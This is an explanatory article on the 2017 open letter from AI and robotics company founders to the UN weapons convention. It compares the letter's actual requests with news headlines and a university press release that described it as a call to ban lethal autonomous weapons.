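# How the 2017 AI Founders' Letter to the UN Was Reported as a Call for a Ban

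## What did the 2017 letter ask the United Nations to do?

On 21 August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including Elon Musk, published an open letter about weapons that choose and attack their own targets. They addressed it to the member states of a United Nations weapons convention and asked them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" appeared in headlines about the letter but not in the letter itself. James Madison University's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017) reproduces the Guardian's headline, and IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, printed the letter's closing plea under a headline about industry urging the UN to ban the weapons.

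### The weapons and the convention

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and headline writers prefer the term "killer robot". AI and robotics researchers had written an open letter about these weapons two years earlier. That letter, Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a set description and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and drones whose targets a human picks.

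In 2017, diplomats had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, which a ban would need. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Davis and Verbruggen's review of that year for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes delegates disagreeing over whether a definition should include systems already in service, whether it should cover defensive systems, and how to distinguish full autonomy from partial.

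The convention in question is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), negotiated in 1980. Its full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons", and it contains both kinds of rule. The main text holds general provisions, while five protocols cover particular weapons. According to a summary by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, Protocol IV, from 1995, prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. States agreed to it before anyone had used such a weapon. The rules on landmines are less strict. An army may still lay anti-personnel mines if a detector can find them and they destroy or deactivate themselves, and mines inside a fenced, marked and monitored area don't have to meet the second condition. Protocol III forbids attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons but leaves the weapons themselves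 lawful, which is why the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls it a restriction and the laser protocol a ban.

Any member state (a "High Contracting Party") may propose a further protocol. The convention had 125 members at the end of 2017, and they work by consensus, so one objector can hold up a decision. An appeal to the CCW to act on a weapon is not necessarily an appeal for a ban, because its members have banned some weapons and only restricted the use of others.

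A ban here means a legal prohibition of a whole class of weapon, covering its use and often its development and production. Regulation limits how a weapon may be built or used without outlawing it. People in the field distinguished the two in 2017. Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017), a response to the founders' letter, mentions doubts that countries could agree on "regulations or a ban". Governments also made the distinction. According to Davis and Verbruggen, 22 states favoured a prohibition by the end of the year. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, proposed a binding instrument to regulate the weapons, and France and Germany suggested a political declaration. The United States and Russia thought it too early to aim for tangible outcomes.

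Nine years later, states still have not made the choice. In November 2026 they agreed to hold UN talks aimed at regulation by 2028. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries backed the move. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The compromise leaves open whether any future rules will be binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

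### The cancelled meeting

CCW states discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 they moved the subject to a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Under the terms in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the group would meet for ten days in 2017, with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill in the chair, and report to the convention's annual meeting that November. It had not yet been told to draft a treaty. Its agenda began with a working definition and went on to the laws of war, accountability, ethics, regional and global stability, the risk of an arms race, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups outside state control.

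The first session was planned for April, or for 21 to 25 August if the money had not arrived by 1 March. It did not take place in April, and on 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to preside over the convention's meetings that year, announced that the August session was cancelled for lack of funds. Several states were behind with their dues, but Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017) attributes 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties to Brazil. Davis and Verbruggen also cite a UN accounting system that requires all the money for a meeting to be in hand before it starts. The November session remained scheduled, but Arms Control Association's *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks* (2017) reported that it would go ahead only if enough funds came in.

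In their letter, the founders regretted that the GGE's first meeting, "due to start today", would not happen, but it had been cancelled nearly three months earlier. The planned start in Geneva, 21 August, coincided with the opening in Melbourne of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the largest gatherings in the field. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales and an organiser of both the 2015 and the 2017 letters, released the new letter there, together with a press release from his university that, unlike the letter, used the word "ban".

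### Who signed, and how many

The signatories wrote as founders and directors of companies. The press release, republished as Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), presents the letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics firms on the issue. Musk signed for SpaceX and Tesla, and Mustafa Suleyman for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI researchers, signed for companies they had founded alongside their research. Ryan Gariepy signed first, for the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, until then the only company to have formally called for a ban. Other signatories include makers of industrial, household and underwater robots, and a Singaporean drone entrepreneur who listed his former post as a naval warfare operations officer.

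Accounts of the letter give different totals of signatories, mostly because Walsh kept collecting names. At release, 116 founders from 26 countries had signed. By 25 August the total had risen to 126 from 28 countries, the number in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*. The letter's present web page, Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), shows 110 "signatures", although nobody had withdrawn. The counter matches the number of lines in the list, and co-founders of one company often share a line. The list has 138 names from 28 countries, but 137 people, since one Indian founder appears twice under two spellings.

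An early copy of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, now among the Dutch government's official papers, has 115 names by the same method of counting, one short of the official total. None is from Latvia or New Zealand, which later brought the number of countries to 28. Suleyman is the only signatory from DeepMind in that copy. Geoffrey Hinton and Suleyman's co-founder Demis Hassabis signed later, so an account that puts either of them among the original 116 is wrong. The appeal itself did not change, apart from a date in brackets after the word "today".

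### The requests, one by one

The letter has fewer than 300 words. The founders first explain that they are writing because their companies build technology that others may "repurpose" for weapons. Before making their requests, they welcome the GGE, offer it their engineers' technical advice and commend the choice of Gill as chair.

The signatories ask the states taking part in the GGE to work hard at "finding means to prevent an arms race", but leave the choice of means to the diplomats. States could try to prevent an arms race by outlawing the weapon, capping numbers, controlling exports or agreeing to inspections, and the sentence doesn't favour any of these.

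In the same sentence, the founders also ask for civilians to be protected from the weapons' "misuse". This word suggests regulation more strongly than any other in the letter, because it implies that some other use would be acceptable. It suits a rule like the one on incendiary weapons, under which the weapon stays lawful but may not be used against civilians. It would be a strange word in the laser protocol, whose drafters objected to blinding people at all. The word may be weak evidence, though, because the founders were writing an appeal and may not have had this legal distinction in mind.

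The founders also want states to avoid "the destabilizing effects of these technologies", so the thing to avoid is again an effect. The word "technologies" is loose too, because the founders have just used it for what their own companies make, which they can hardly have wanted to outlaw.

The GGE's agenda already included arms races and instability, as well as the risk that the weapons would reach terrorists, which the founders raise a few lines later. The founders were largely asking the delegates to do the work they had agreed to do, and to take it seriously.

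The letter next makes a procedural request, urging states to "double their efforts" at the November session because the August one was cancelled. This is its only request with a date. The request was modest, since the November session lasted five days and was meant to produce a report.

In the last paragraph, the founders warn that lethal autonomous weapons threaten to become "the third revolution in warfare". Once developed, these weapons will let wars grow larger and move too fast for people to follow. Despots and terrorists could use them against innocent populations, and hackers could make them behave in undesirable ways. The founders say there is little time to act because this "Pandora's box", once open, "will be hard to close". They end by pleading for a way to protect everyone from "these dangers".

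This paragraph leans towards prevention. "Once developed" places the turning point at the moment someone builds the weapon, before it reaches a battlefield. Taken literally, the image of the box means that the lid has to stay shut, and a rule about how armies may use the weapon would come after it had been opened. A reader could easily conclude that the founders wanted the weapons never to exist. But the image is about timing, and states can act early with limits as well as with a prohibition. Similarly, the "dangers" in the closing plea are the scale and speed of war, terror and hacking, which a ban would address but effective limits might address too.

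The letter does not use "ban", "prohibit", "treaty", "regulate", "protocol" or "moratorium" in any form. The convention's full name includes the word "Prohibitions", but the founders used the short name. At least one news outlet noticed the letter's milder wording straight away. Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release and described its request as one for strict oversight.

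### What an explicit demand looked like

The organisers already had a model for requesting a ban in the researchers' letter of 2015. That letter concludes that a military AI arms race is a bad idea and that states should prevent it "by a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Much of the 2017 text echoes it, including the phrase "third revolution in warfare" and the references to terrorists and dictators. Both letters aim to prevent an arms race, but the founders wrote "finding means" where the researchers wrote "by a ban". The founders also cited no precedents, whereas the researchers cited several, including the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers.

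The ban that researchers proposed in 2015 had its own limits. It covered only "offensive" weapons, which left room for defensive systems such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and only those "beyond meaningful human control", which exempted any weapon that people supervise closely enough. The researchers defined neither phrase. Davis and Verbruggen report that when the GGE finally met in November 2017, most governments agreed that humans must keep some control over the choice of targets, but they could not agree on what meaningful control involved.

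The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked for more. Its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), issued at the Campaign's launch in London that April, called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on the development, production, and use" of these weapons through an international treaty and national laws, with no exception for defence. The demand also goes further than the CCW's own model of a pre-emptive ban, the laser protocol, which covers use and transfer but not development or production. In August 2017, the Campaign urged governments to heed the founders' letter and wanted states to start negotiating a new CCW protocol of this kind by the end of 2018.

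A demand for a ban can also be indirect. At a CCW meeting in April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that the Campaign sees a requirement of meaningful human control and a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons as "two sides of the same coin". If the law required such control over every weapon, a weapon without it would be illegal, even if the law never used the word "ban". By that reasoning, a letter that insisted on human control would in effect have called for a ban, but the founders' letter does not mention human control.

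## Where did the word "ban" come from?

The organisers themselves used the word "ban". The University of New South Wales (UNSW) wrote in the headline of its press release that the world's top AI and robotics companies urge the United Nations "to ban lethal autonomous weapons". It wrote in the first sentence that the letter urges the UN to address the challenge of these weapons "and ban their use internationally". A journalist who read only that far had good reason to report a call for a ban.

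The headline and the first sentence don't quite match, since a ban on use alone would still let an army build and store the weapons. But the rest of the release also presents the letter as a call for a ban. UNSW described Clearpath Robotics as the only company that had formally called for a ban before, which makes sense only if the new signatories had now called for one too. UNSW also mentioned the 19 states that wanted an outright ban at the time, and quoted Toby Walsh, Ryan Gariepy and Stuart Russell, who each supported one in their own name. The word "ban" appears in some form nine times before the list of media downloads, but never in a passage quoted from the letter. Reporters could have checked the full letter, which was among the downloads.

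UNSW also published milder versions. On its news site, UNSW's *World's tech leaders urge UN to ban killer robots* keeps the word in the headline, but its first sentence, in which the founders urge the UN against opening the "Pandora's box" of lethal robot weapons, is much closer to the letter. On the university's computer science site, UNSW's *Open Letter to UN* reuses the text of the press release, but in its headline the companies urge the UN "to act on" the weapons, and its first sentence ends before the words about banning their use. This page counts 137 founders, so somebody edited it after 25 August, when the total was 126, though the wording may be older than the number. UNSW did not explain why the versions differ.

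The version that reached the press has the ban in its first sentence. Process Online, an Australian trade site, ran it on 21 August as *World's top AI and robotics companies urge UN to ban lethal autonomous* (2017), with the university as author and the headline almost unchanged.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts the 2015 and 2017 letters on its website, also wrote its own article. Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer*, reported that the company leaders were "calling on the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons", and quoted most of the letter's last two paragraphs, which contain no such call. Conn described the 2015 letter, which did ask for a ban, as a call on countries to avoid an AI arms race. The two descriptions would have been more accurate if swapped. In an email that Conn quoted, Walsh was more careful, writing of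 an urgent need to act and prevent an arms race, and of the industry's "strong support for this".

### The coverage of August 2017

About twenty articles from the last days of August show how the word spread, but they are too few to establish how common the claim was.

Several outlets reported, without giving a source, that the founders themselves had asked for a ban. Holley (2017) wrote in the Washington Post story *Elon Musk calls for ban on killer robots*, reprinted by the Everett Herald in Washington state, that Musk had joined more than 100 experts "to call for a United Nations ban". Holley mentioned what the letter asks for, including the prevention of an arms race, only further down. CNN's *Elon Musk backs call for global ban on killer robots* (2017) quotes Walsh and Gariepy in words from the press release, so its reporters had probably read the release. In the New Statesman, Varghese's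 *Bots on the ground* (2017) extended the ban to development as well as use, and called the founders "researchers", which the 2015 signatories had been.

The Los Angeles Times gave the broadest version in *Elon Musk and AI experts urge U.N. to ban artificial intelligence* (2017), reporting that the founders asked for a ban on "the use of AI in weapons". Taken literally, that would outlaw a drone that navigates by itself while a person chooses its targets. Neither the letter nor the press release went that far. The newspaper took its account of the dangers mostly from the 2015 letter, which it quoted at length without mentioning that this was the one that had called for a ban.

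Some journalists may also have picked up the word "ban" from other news reports, without ever seeing the press release. The Washington Times (2017) reported an open letter "urging the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons" and followed this with long quotations that do not mention a ban. It credited the Los Angeles Times with the news that the UN meeting had moved to November. Its list of the continents where the signatories' companies were based matches CNN's, and both omit Australia, where nine of the founders worked.

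In other cases the request changes within a single article. *Tech leaders warn against 'Pandora's box' of robotic weapons* (2017), from the French news agency AFP, has no "ban" in its headline but begins with Musk leading "demands for a global ban". In the next paragraph, the letter calls only for "action to prevent the development" of the weapons. WBUR's *Elon Musk, Tech Leaders Ask U.N. To Ban Automated Weapons* (2017), a notice for a radio segment, softens the request to "consider banning" in its text. *Elon Musk signs open letter appealing to ban creation of ‘killer robots’* (2017), from the Inquirer in the Philippines, opens by accurately reporting that the founders urged the UN to find ways of preventing an arms race. Editors often write the headlines for other people's articles, which could explain the WBUR and Inquirer cases but not AFP's, where the change comes between one sentence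 and the next.

The BBC's report changed in a similar way as others reprinted it. Its headline was about a "third revolution in warfare", according to a link to the story on IT Security Guru, a British news site. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, credited its version to the BBC but ran it under the headline *Experts call for UN to ban killer robots* (2017). The text also differs. In the copy in the Financial Express of Bangladesh, the 116 experts "are calling for a ban", whereas RNZ's version refers to "the letter calling for a ban". The BBC may have revised its report during the day, so RNZ did not necessarily make the change.

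IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* also reports a call for a ban in its first sentence, even though it prints the whole letter directly below. The magazine called the letter a renewal of the 2015 call, and anyone who thought of it that way would have expected the same demand. Its reporter noticed how open the closing plea was and asked Walsh how states should "find a way". Walsh replied that he himself believed in a ban. Of the outlets in the table, only Fortune named the press release as its source for the ban, in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017).

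| Outlet | Headline | What the founders want, according to the article | Source given for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post (Holley) | "calls for ban on killer robots" | A UN ban; later, prevention of an arms race | None |
| CNN | "backs call for global ban" | A UN ban | None |
| Los Angeles Times | "urge U.N. to ban artificial intelligence in weapons" | A ban on the use of AI in weapons | None |
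| AFP | "warn against 'Pandora's box'" | "A global ban", then "action" | None |
| WBUR | "Ask U.N. To Ban Automated Weapons" | That the UN "consider banning" them | None |
| Inquirer | "appealing to ban creation of 'killer robots'" | Ways of preventing an arms race | None |
| RNZ | "call for UN to ban killer robots" | "Action", then a ban | None (text credited to the BBC) |
| IEEE Spectrum | "Urges United Nations to Ban" | A ban, followed by the full letter | None |
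| Fortune (Morris) | "Call for Total Ban" | "Strict oversight" | The press release |

### "Total ban" and "morally wrong"

Morris's Fortune article is timestamped 1:51 pm Eastern time on 20 August, about seven hours before the organisers' news conference in Melbourne was due to start, so Morris must have worked from documents issued in advance. Morris called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release and quoted the release as calling for "a ban on their use internationally", a slight rewording of UNSW's sentence.

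The demand grew stronger at each step. The letter contains no call for a ban, UNSW added one for a ban on use, and Fortune's headline made the ban total, which nothing in the article supports. Morris's phrase for the request, "strict oversight", isn't in the letter either, but it is a looser paraphrase that suggests regulation. Anyone who read past the headline would have learned where the stronger demand came from.

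Many people read only the headline, which can change when an article is reprinted. The World Economic Forum republished Morris's text as *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017). Its editors dropped "total" from the headline but kept "ban". They also wrote in the photo caption that "the campaign to stop 'killer robots'" was calling for strict oversight, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban.

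TechSpot, a technology news site, wrongly reported both that the letter calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally wrong" and that it recommends adding them to the weapons banned under the CCW. The phrase "morally wrong" comes from Yoshua Bengio's statement for the press release. He said he had signed partly because the international community ought to handle these weapons as it had handled "some other morally wrong weapons (biological, chemical, nuclear)". The word "other" implies that he thought autonomous weapons were morally wrong too, but he was giving his own reasons for signing. His three examples are also not conventional weapons, so they fall outside the CCW.

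TechSpot probably got Bengio's remark through the BBC's report. RNZ and the Financial Express published versions of that report in which "experts" call the technology "morally wrong" and want it added to the CCW's list of banned weapons. TechSpot made the same two claims in the same order but attributed them to the letter. One man's remark was thus attributed first to a group and then to a letter the group had signed. TechSpot's writer also seems to have mixed in the researchers' 2015 letter, since the article names gunpowder and nuclear arms as the earlier revolutions in warfare, and those examples appear in that letter but not in the founders'.

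Holley's Washington Post story makes a different mistake. It includes Israel and South Korea among the signatories' countries, but nobody from either country signed. Neither appears in the early copy of the signatory list in the Dutch government's papers, the longer version posted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the Future of Life Institute's current page, or the press release, which names all 26 original countries.

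Holley may have confused two lists. Later in the story he quotes Human Rights Watch on the countries that are developing autonomous weapons: the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. All of Holley's six countries except France are on that list, and he introduces it by saying that development is under way "in many of those same countries". The error made the appeal look stronger because it made it seem that founders in two more of the countries developing the weapons had signed the letter, when none had.

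BetaNews' *Elon Musk and other tech leaders form The Campaign to Stop Killer* made a different error by reporting that the signatories had formed the Campaign, which had existed since 2013. Readers who believed this would have assumed that the founders shared the Campaign's demand for a comprehensive ban.

### Reports that kept to the letter

Other journalists had the same press release but handled it differently. TechCentral.ie's *AI experts call for action against autonomous weapons* (2017), an Irish site's version of a news agency story, reproduces Gariepy's and Russell's statements in favour of a ban without attributing them to the letter. Its first sentence is less accurate, saying that the letter asks the UN "to halt the use" of the weapons, which echoes UNSW's wording. *Tech leaders warn UN of killer robots threat* (2017), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, avoids the problem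 by describing the request as one for "safeguards" and quoting the sentence about preventing an arms race.

The Australian edition of Computerworld asked whether the experts wanted a ban, and answered that some signatories had gone "a step further than the language of the letter". This is probably the most accurate short description any news outlet gave at the time, because it reports the support for a ban and attributes it to those signatories.

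*Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts pen letter to the UN*, an article on the British technology site Alphr, compares the two open letters and concludes that the new one "stops short" of the outright ban demanded in 2015. The writer found this "slightly odd", because it was hard to think of any other way to protect people from the weapons. The article therefore separates what the founders wrote from what the writer thought they must want, a distinction that many headlines did not make. By 22 August, Simonite (2017) had criticised those headlines in the Wired article *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, which named the Guardian and the Washington Post as having run misleading ones.

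### How the campaigners described it

The organisations that most wanted a ban did not at first claim that the founders had asked for one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots headed its post "Company founders demand UN action on killer robots" and described the letter as "demanding urgent action". It correctly attributed the quoted support for a treaty to Russell and the phrase "morally wrong weapons" to Bengio. Near the end of the post, the Campaign urged states to adopt a ban, but presented this as its own position.

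Human Rights Watch, which helped to lead the Campaign, also separated the letter's request from its own demands in a post on 23 August. The post describes the letter as a call for "diplomatic action to prevent the development and use" of the weapons, which is somewhat firmer than the founders' wording but does not specify the means. Human Rights Watch then demanded national laws banning the weapons in advance and treaty negotiations the following year, outside the CCW if necessary.

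A third group, the British disarmament organisation Article 36, contrasted the two letters explicitly. Its *We do not have long to act* said that the founders had called on the CCW "to redouble its effort", whereas the scientists and engineers of 2015 had "called for a ban". Article 36 mentioned its own support for a prohibition only in the last line.

These descriptions carry some weight as evidence. A reported demand for a ban from Musk and more than 100 other founders would have helped all three organisations, so they had no motive to understate what the letter asked for. They also worked with treaty texts and were used to distinguishing a call for action from a call for a ban.

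The Campaign went further on 30 August, at a meeting on autonomous weapons that Germany had arranged for diplomats. In *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, the Campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2017), went through the letter almost paragraph by paragraph, mostly in the founders' own words, but left out the sentence with their main requests, the one that least resembles a call for a ban. She told the diplomats that the letter "should be viewed as supporting that earlier call", meaning the demand of 2015. Her reasons were that many of the founders had signed both letters and that the new one raised multiple concerns and demanded preventive action. Unlike the press release, her statement presented the ban as an interpretation of the letter and gave reasons for reading it that way.

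## Can the letter fairly be read as a call for a ban?

By the time Wareham spoke to the diplomats, several commentators had already argued in public that the founders had not asked for a ban.

### The critics

Simonite, the Wired journalist who called the headlines misleading, made the most cautious claim. He wrote that the letter "doesn't explicitly call for a ban", which leaves open whether it does so implicitly. He acknowledged that one of the organisers had suggested it did.

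His account of what the founders were doing instead is weaker. He says the letter "offers technical advice" to the new UN committee. The founders did offer it, in one sentence near the start that describes many of their researchers and engineers as eager to help. But they gave no advice in the letter, and much of the rest is pleading. They "entreat" states to find means of preventing an arms race, "urge" them to double their efforts and "implore" them to find a way to protect everyone. Simonite thought trying to ban the weapons outright was probably a waste of time, and he made the letter sound tamer than it is.

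Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon before joining the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His view became firmer over a few weeks. The summary of an interview from 22 August, CNAS's *Paul Scharre Discusses Open Letter on Autonomous Weapons* (2017), says that some people had read the letter as a call for a ban but that Scharre didn't think it was "that clear cut". Within a week he had written in The Cipher Brief, a national security site, that the letter "leaves the solution vague". He found this striking because the researchers of 2015 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had both named their solution. In September he gave a fairer summary than Simonite's, writing in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* that the letter "did not call for a ban" but did demand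 some kind of action.

Scharre also misdescribed the letter. In The Cipher Brief, he wrote that the founders described a Pandora's box "that should never be opened", but they wrote only that it would be hard to close. His error makes the letter sound more like a call for a ban than it is, which works against his own argument.

He also quotes Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar at Yale, who considered the nuance "clearly intentional". He doesn't give her reasons, but a comparison with the 2015 letter supports her. Walsh helped to organise both letters. The second reuses phrases from the first but leaves out its final demand, which is unlikely to be an oversight. Still, there are many possible reasons for a deliberate omission, and this one doesn't mean that the founders opposed a ban.

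At least one of the governments the founders addressed read the letter as the critics did. In October 2017 the Dutch foreign minister, A.G. Koenders, sent parliament the cabinet's response, published as *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2017). Koenders listed the founders' main requests accurately, then described the letter as a general appeal that did not go into specific measures, such as a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons. He thought the letter was right to omit such measures, because the debate was complex and the participants' definitions and positions differed widely.

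The Dutch cabinet had reasons to welcome a letter that made no specific demand. It already rejected fully autonomous weapons outside meaningful human control, but for the November session it wanted only a working definition, more discussion of human control and a joint conclusion that all weapons must comply with international law.

### "Effectively" a ban

The organisers answered the critics through a UNSW spokesperson, who told Wired that listing lethal autonomous weapons under the CCW would "effectively" be a ban. This reply shows that the founders called for a ban only if they asked for a listing and a listing amounts to a ban.

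The founders did not ask for a listing, a protocol or any other addition to the treaty, though the idea that they had was already circulating. Morris described the letter as aimed at officials who were "considering adding robotic weapons" to the convention, and in versions of the BBC's report, the experts asked for that addition. The idea may have appeared in several places because the organisers explained the letter to reporters in these terms, but this is a guess.

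The founders could want the CCW's group of experts to work hard without having a new protocol in mind. A defender of the spokesperson could reply that the CCW produces protocols, so an appeal to it must be an appeal for one. But governments were discussing other outcomes in the same forum, including the political declaration that France and Germany favoured, and the group of experts had a mandate only to discuss the subject.

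Listing a weapon under the CCW can restrict its use without banning it. The convention covers mines and incendiary weapons, and armies may still use both within limits. The spokesperson would be right only if the new protocol banned autonomous weapons, as an earlier one banned blinding lasers, or had the same effect, for example by requiring human control. Scharre wrote that the difference between regulation and a ban may be partly semantic, since supporters of a ban would probably claim victory if a treaty outlawed even some forms of autonomy. Whether a listing is effectively a ban therefore depends on what the protocol contains, which the founders did not specify.

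To say that the 2017 letter "effectively" calls for a ban is also partly to concede that it doesn't do so explicitly. The 2015 letter did call for a ban explicitly, so no argument from treaty practice is needed to show it.

### Intention, continuity and the dangers

A more natural argument for reading the letter as a call for a ban is that the organisers meant it that way. UNSW wrote in its press release that the letter urges the UN to ban the use of the weapons. The university ought to have known what the organisers meant, because one of its professors had organised the letter and collected the signatures.

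Walsh was more careful. He told IEEE Spectrum that the new letter was meant to show that industry "supports the concerns of the research community" behind the first letter, and to add impetus to the UN talks. Industry could share the researchers' concerns without supporting their remedy. When asked about the closing plea, Walsh said only that he personally believed in a ban, though he could have pointed to the letter if it had already asked for one. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the press release, he also supports a ban in the first person and hopes that the new letter "will add urgency" to the discussions.

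Even a plain statement of the organiser's intention wouldn't settle whether the letter calls for a ban, because the founders signed the letter, not the press release. An organiser can't add a demand to a text after people have signed it. This argument would be weaker if Walsh had told the founders, when he asked for their signatures, that they were joining a call for a ban. How he described the letter to them is not known.

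One company did describe the letter as a call for a ban. GoodAI (2017), the Czech firm of signatory Marek Rosa, announced on 22 August that it had signed to "collectively urge the United Nations to ban" killer robots. The post's headline also said GoodAI supported a ban, so the company's own position is clear. The post is less useful as evidence of what founders thought they were signing, because GoodAI published it after the press release had gone out and used some of the same language, including "top" AI firms. Whoever wrote the post may have taken the description of the letter from the release.

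Another argument, which Wareham used, is that the 2017 letter continued the 2015 one. Scharre, who doubted that the 2017 letter called for a ban, also believed that many of the same people had signed both. Someone who called for a ban in 2015 may well have wanted one in 2017. But a founder who signed only the second letter did not endorse the demands of the first by doing so, and even the 2015 signatories' views are uncertain. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist at the University of Technology Sydney, told IEEE Spectrum that she had signed "the killer robot ban in 2015" because the prospect of state-sponsored killer robots terrified her. Yet she thought that enforcing a ban would be "highly problematic" and might prevent countries such as Australia from developing defensive robots. She concluded that a ban could not be the only strategy. Williams isn't on the founders' list, but a founder who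 had signed in 2015 could have had similar doubts.

Alphr's writer raised the last argument, that only an outright ban could protect people from the dangers. If so, people who ask for protection are in effect asking for a ban, even if they don't use the word. The Pandora's box passage gives this argument some support, since the founders plainly wanted states to act before the weapons spread.

But the claim that only a ban would work is open to dispute. Scharre doubted that a ban would work against the despots and terrorists who most worried the founders. He pointed out that Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad had used chemical weapons despite widespread horror at them. He thought a ban might even backfire if it stopped law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves.

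Ryan Gariepy, the letter's first signatory, supported a ban but also had other measures in mind. When IEEE Spectrum asked him whether a purely technological ban was realistic, he replied that he had not identified any feature that both turns a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one and is easy for an outsider to check. He suggested "proper, auditable fail-safes", so that an attack could be traced to the person who authorised it. He also hoped that the UN talks would produce a shared understanding that wars should not be fought with such weapons, which the magazine said could put pressure on governments even without a specific ban. Gariepy was speaking for himself and not for the other founders, but his answers show that a signatory who took the dangers seriously could consider several remedies.

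Asking for a result is also different from asking for the measure needed to achieve it. Residents who ask their council to find a way to stop accidents at a junction have not asked it to close the road, even if closing the road is the only thing that works. The argument from the dangers can show that a ban would be one way to grant the founders' request, and perhaps the best way, but not that they asked for one.

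### What individual signatories wanted

Some of the people behind the letter certainly wanted a ban. The best known of them, Walsh, organised the letter, which was for company founders, but he is not on the list of signatories in either the early copy or the current one. His support for a ban is therefore evidence about the organisers, not the signatories.

Of the founders, Gariepy most clearly supported a ban. In the press release he called the development of lethal autonomous weapons "unwise, unethical" and said that it "should be banned on an international scale". His objection to development went further than UNSW's first sentence, which mentions only use. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, his company had endorsed a ban three years earlier.

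Stuart Russell was just as direct, calling it "imperative" to support the UN's efforts to create a treaty banning the weapons. He overstated those efforts, since states had so far agreed only to begin formal discussions, but he clearly wanted a ban. Russell had also had a leading part in writing the 2015 letter. He told Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that signing it committed people only to arguing for a ban. In theory, he said, a signatory could still work on AI weapons, for example to defend a country against unprovoked AI attacks by a larger enemy. He added that nobody was actively discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, because they don't kill anyone.

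Yoshua Bengio came close to calling for a ban, without using the word, when he compared autonomous weapons with biological, chemical and nuclear ones. Treaties prohibit biological and chemical weapons outright. Nuclear weapons are a weaker example, because in August 2017 no global treaty banning them was in force and several countries openly possessed them. Bengio's comparison still reads most naturally as support for a prohibition.

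Elon Musk's name was in many of the headlines, but the press release contains no statement from him. The best evidence of his position is that he signed the 2015 letter; the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists him among the letter's notable signatories. He had therefore called for a ban two years earlier, but only on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. It would have been defensible to report that Musk supported a ban, but the headlines that had him calling for one in August 2017 attributed to him a new demand that he is not known to have made.

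Mustafa Suleyman's position is harder to establish. Alphr called him and Musk "veterans of the last letter", which would mean that he had also backed the 2015 call for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does not name him in its list of notable signatories, which includes his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, or in its comments when the letter came out, which mentioned Hassabis and 21 of DeepMind's engineers, developers and research scientists. Suleyman may have been among the thousands of less prominent signatories, or Alphr may have confused the two founders. Defense One (2018) reported that he signed a pledge against the weapons that year, but that is no evidence of what he meant in 2017.

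Most of the other founders, more than 100 of the original 116, have made no known individual statement. Some of them probably signed the 2015 letter too, and many may have wanted a ban. But the founders whose views are known are not a representative sample, because UNSW chose whom to quote. Its headline used the word "ban", so it had little reason to look for a signatory with doubts.

### Why the text is vague

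Nobody involved seems to have published an account of how they drafted the 2017 letter. Explanations for its wording are therefore conjecture, though some are better supported than others.

Scharre inferred from the letter's text that the signatories did not agree on a remedy. The researchers' 2015 demand was already limited, and he reasoned that founders who would not go even that far probably had no common position. They could have disagreed about which weapons to ban. In his article for the World Economic Forum, Scharre noted that more than 30 countries already used human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships, vehicles and bases, so any ban would have to distinguish the new weapons from those. The few founders known to have spoken about a ban supported it, but this is only weak evidence against him because of how UNSW selected them.

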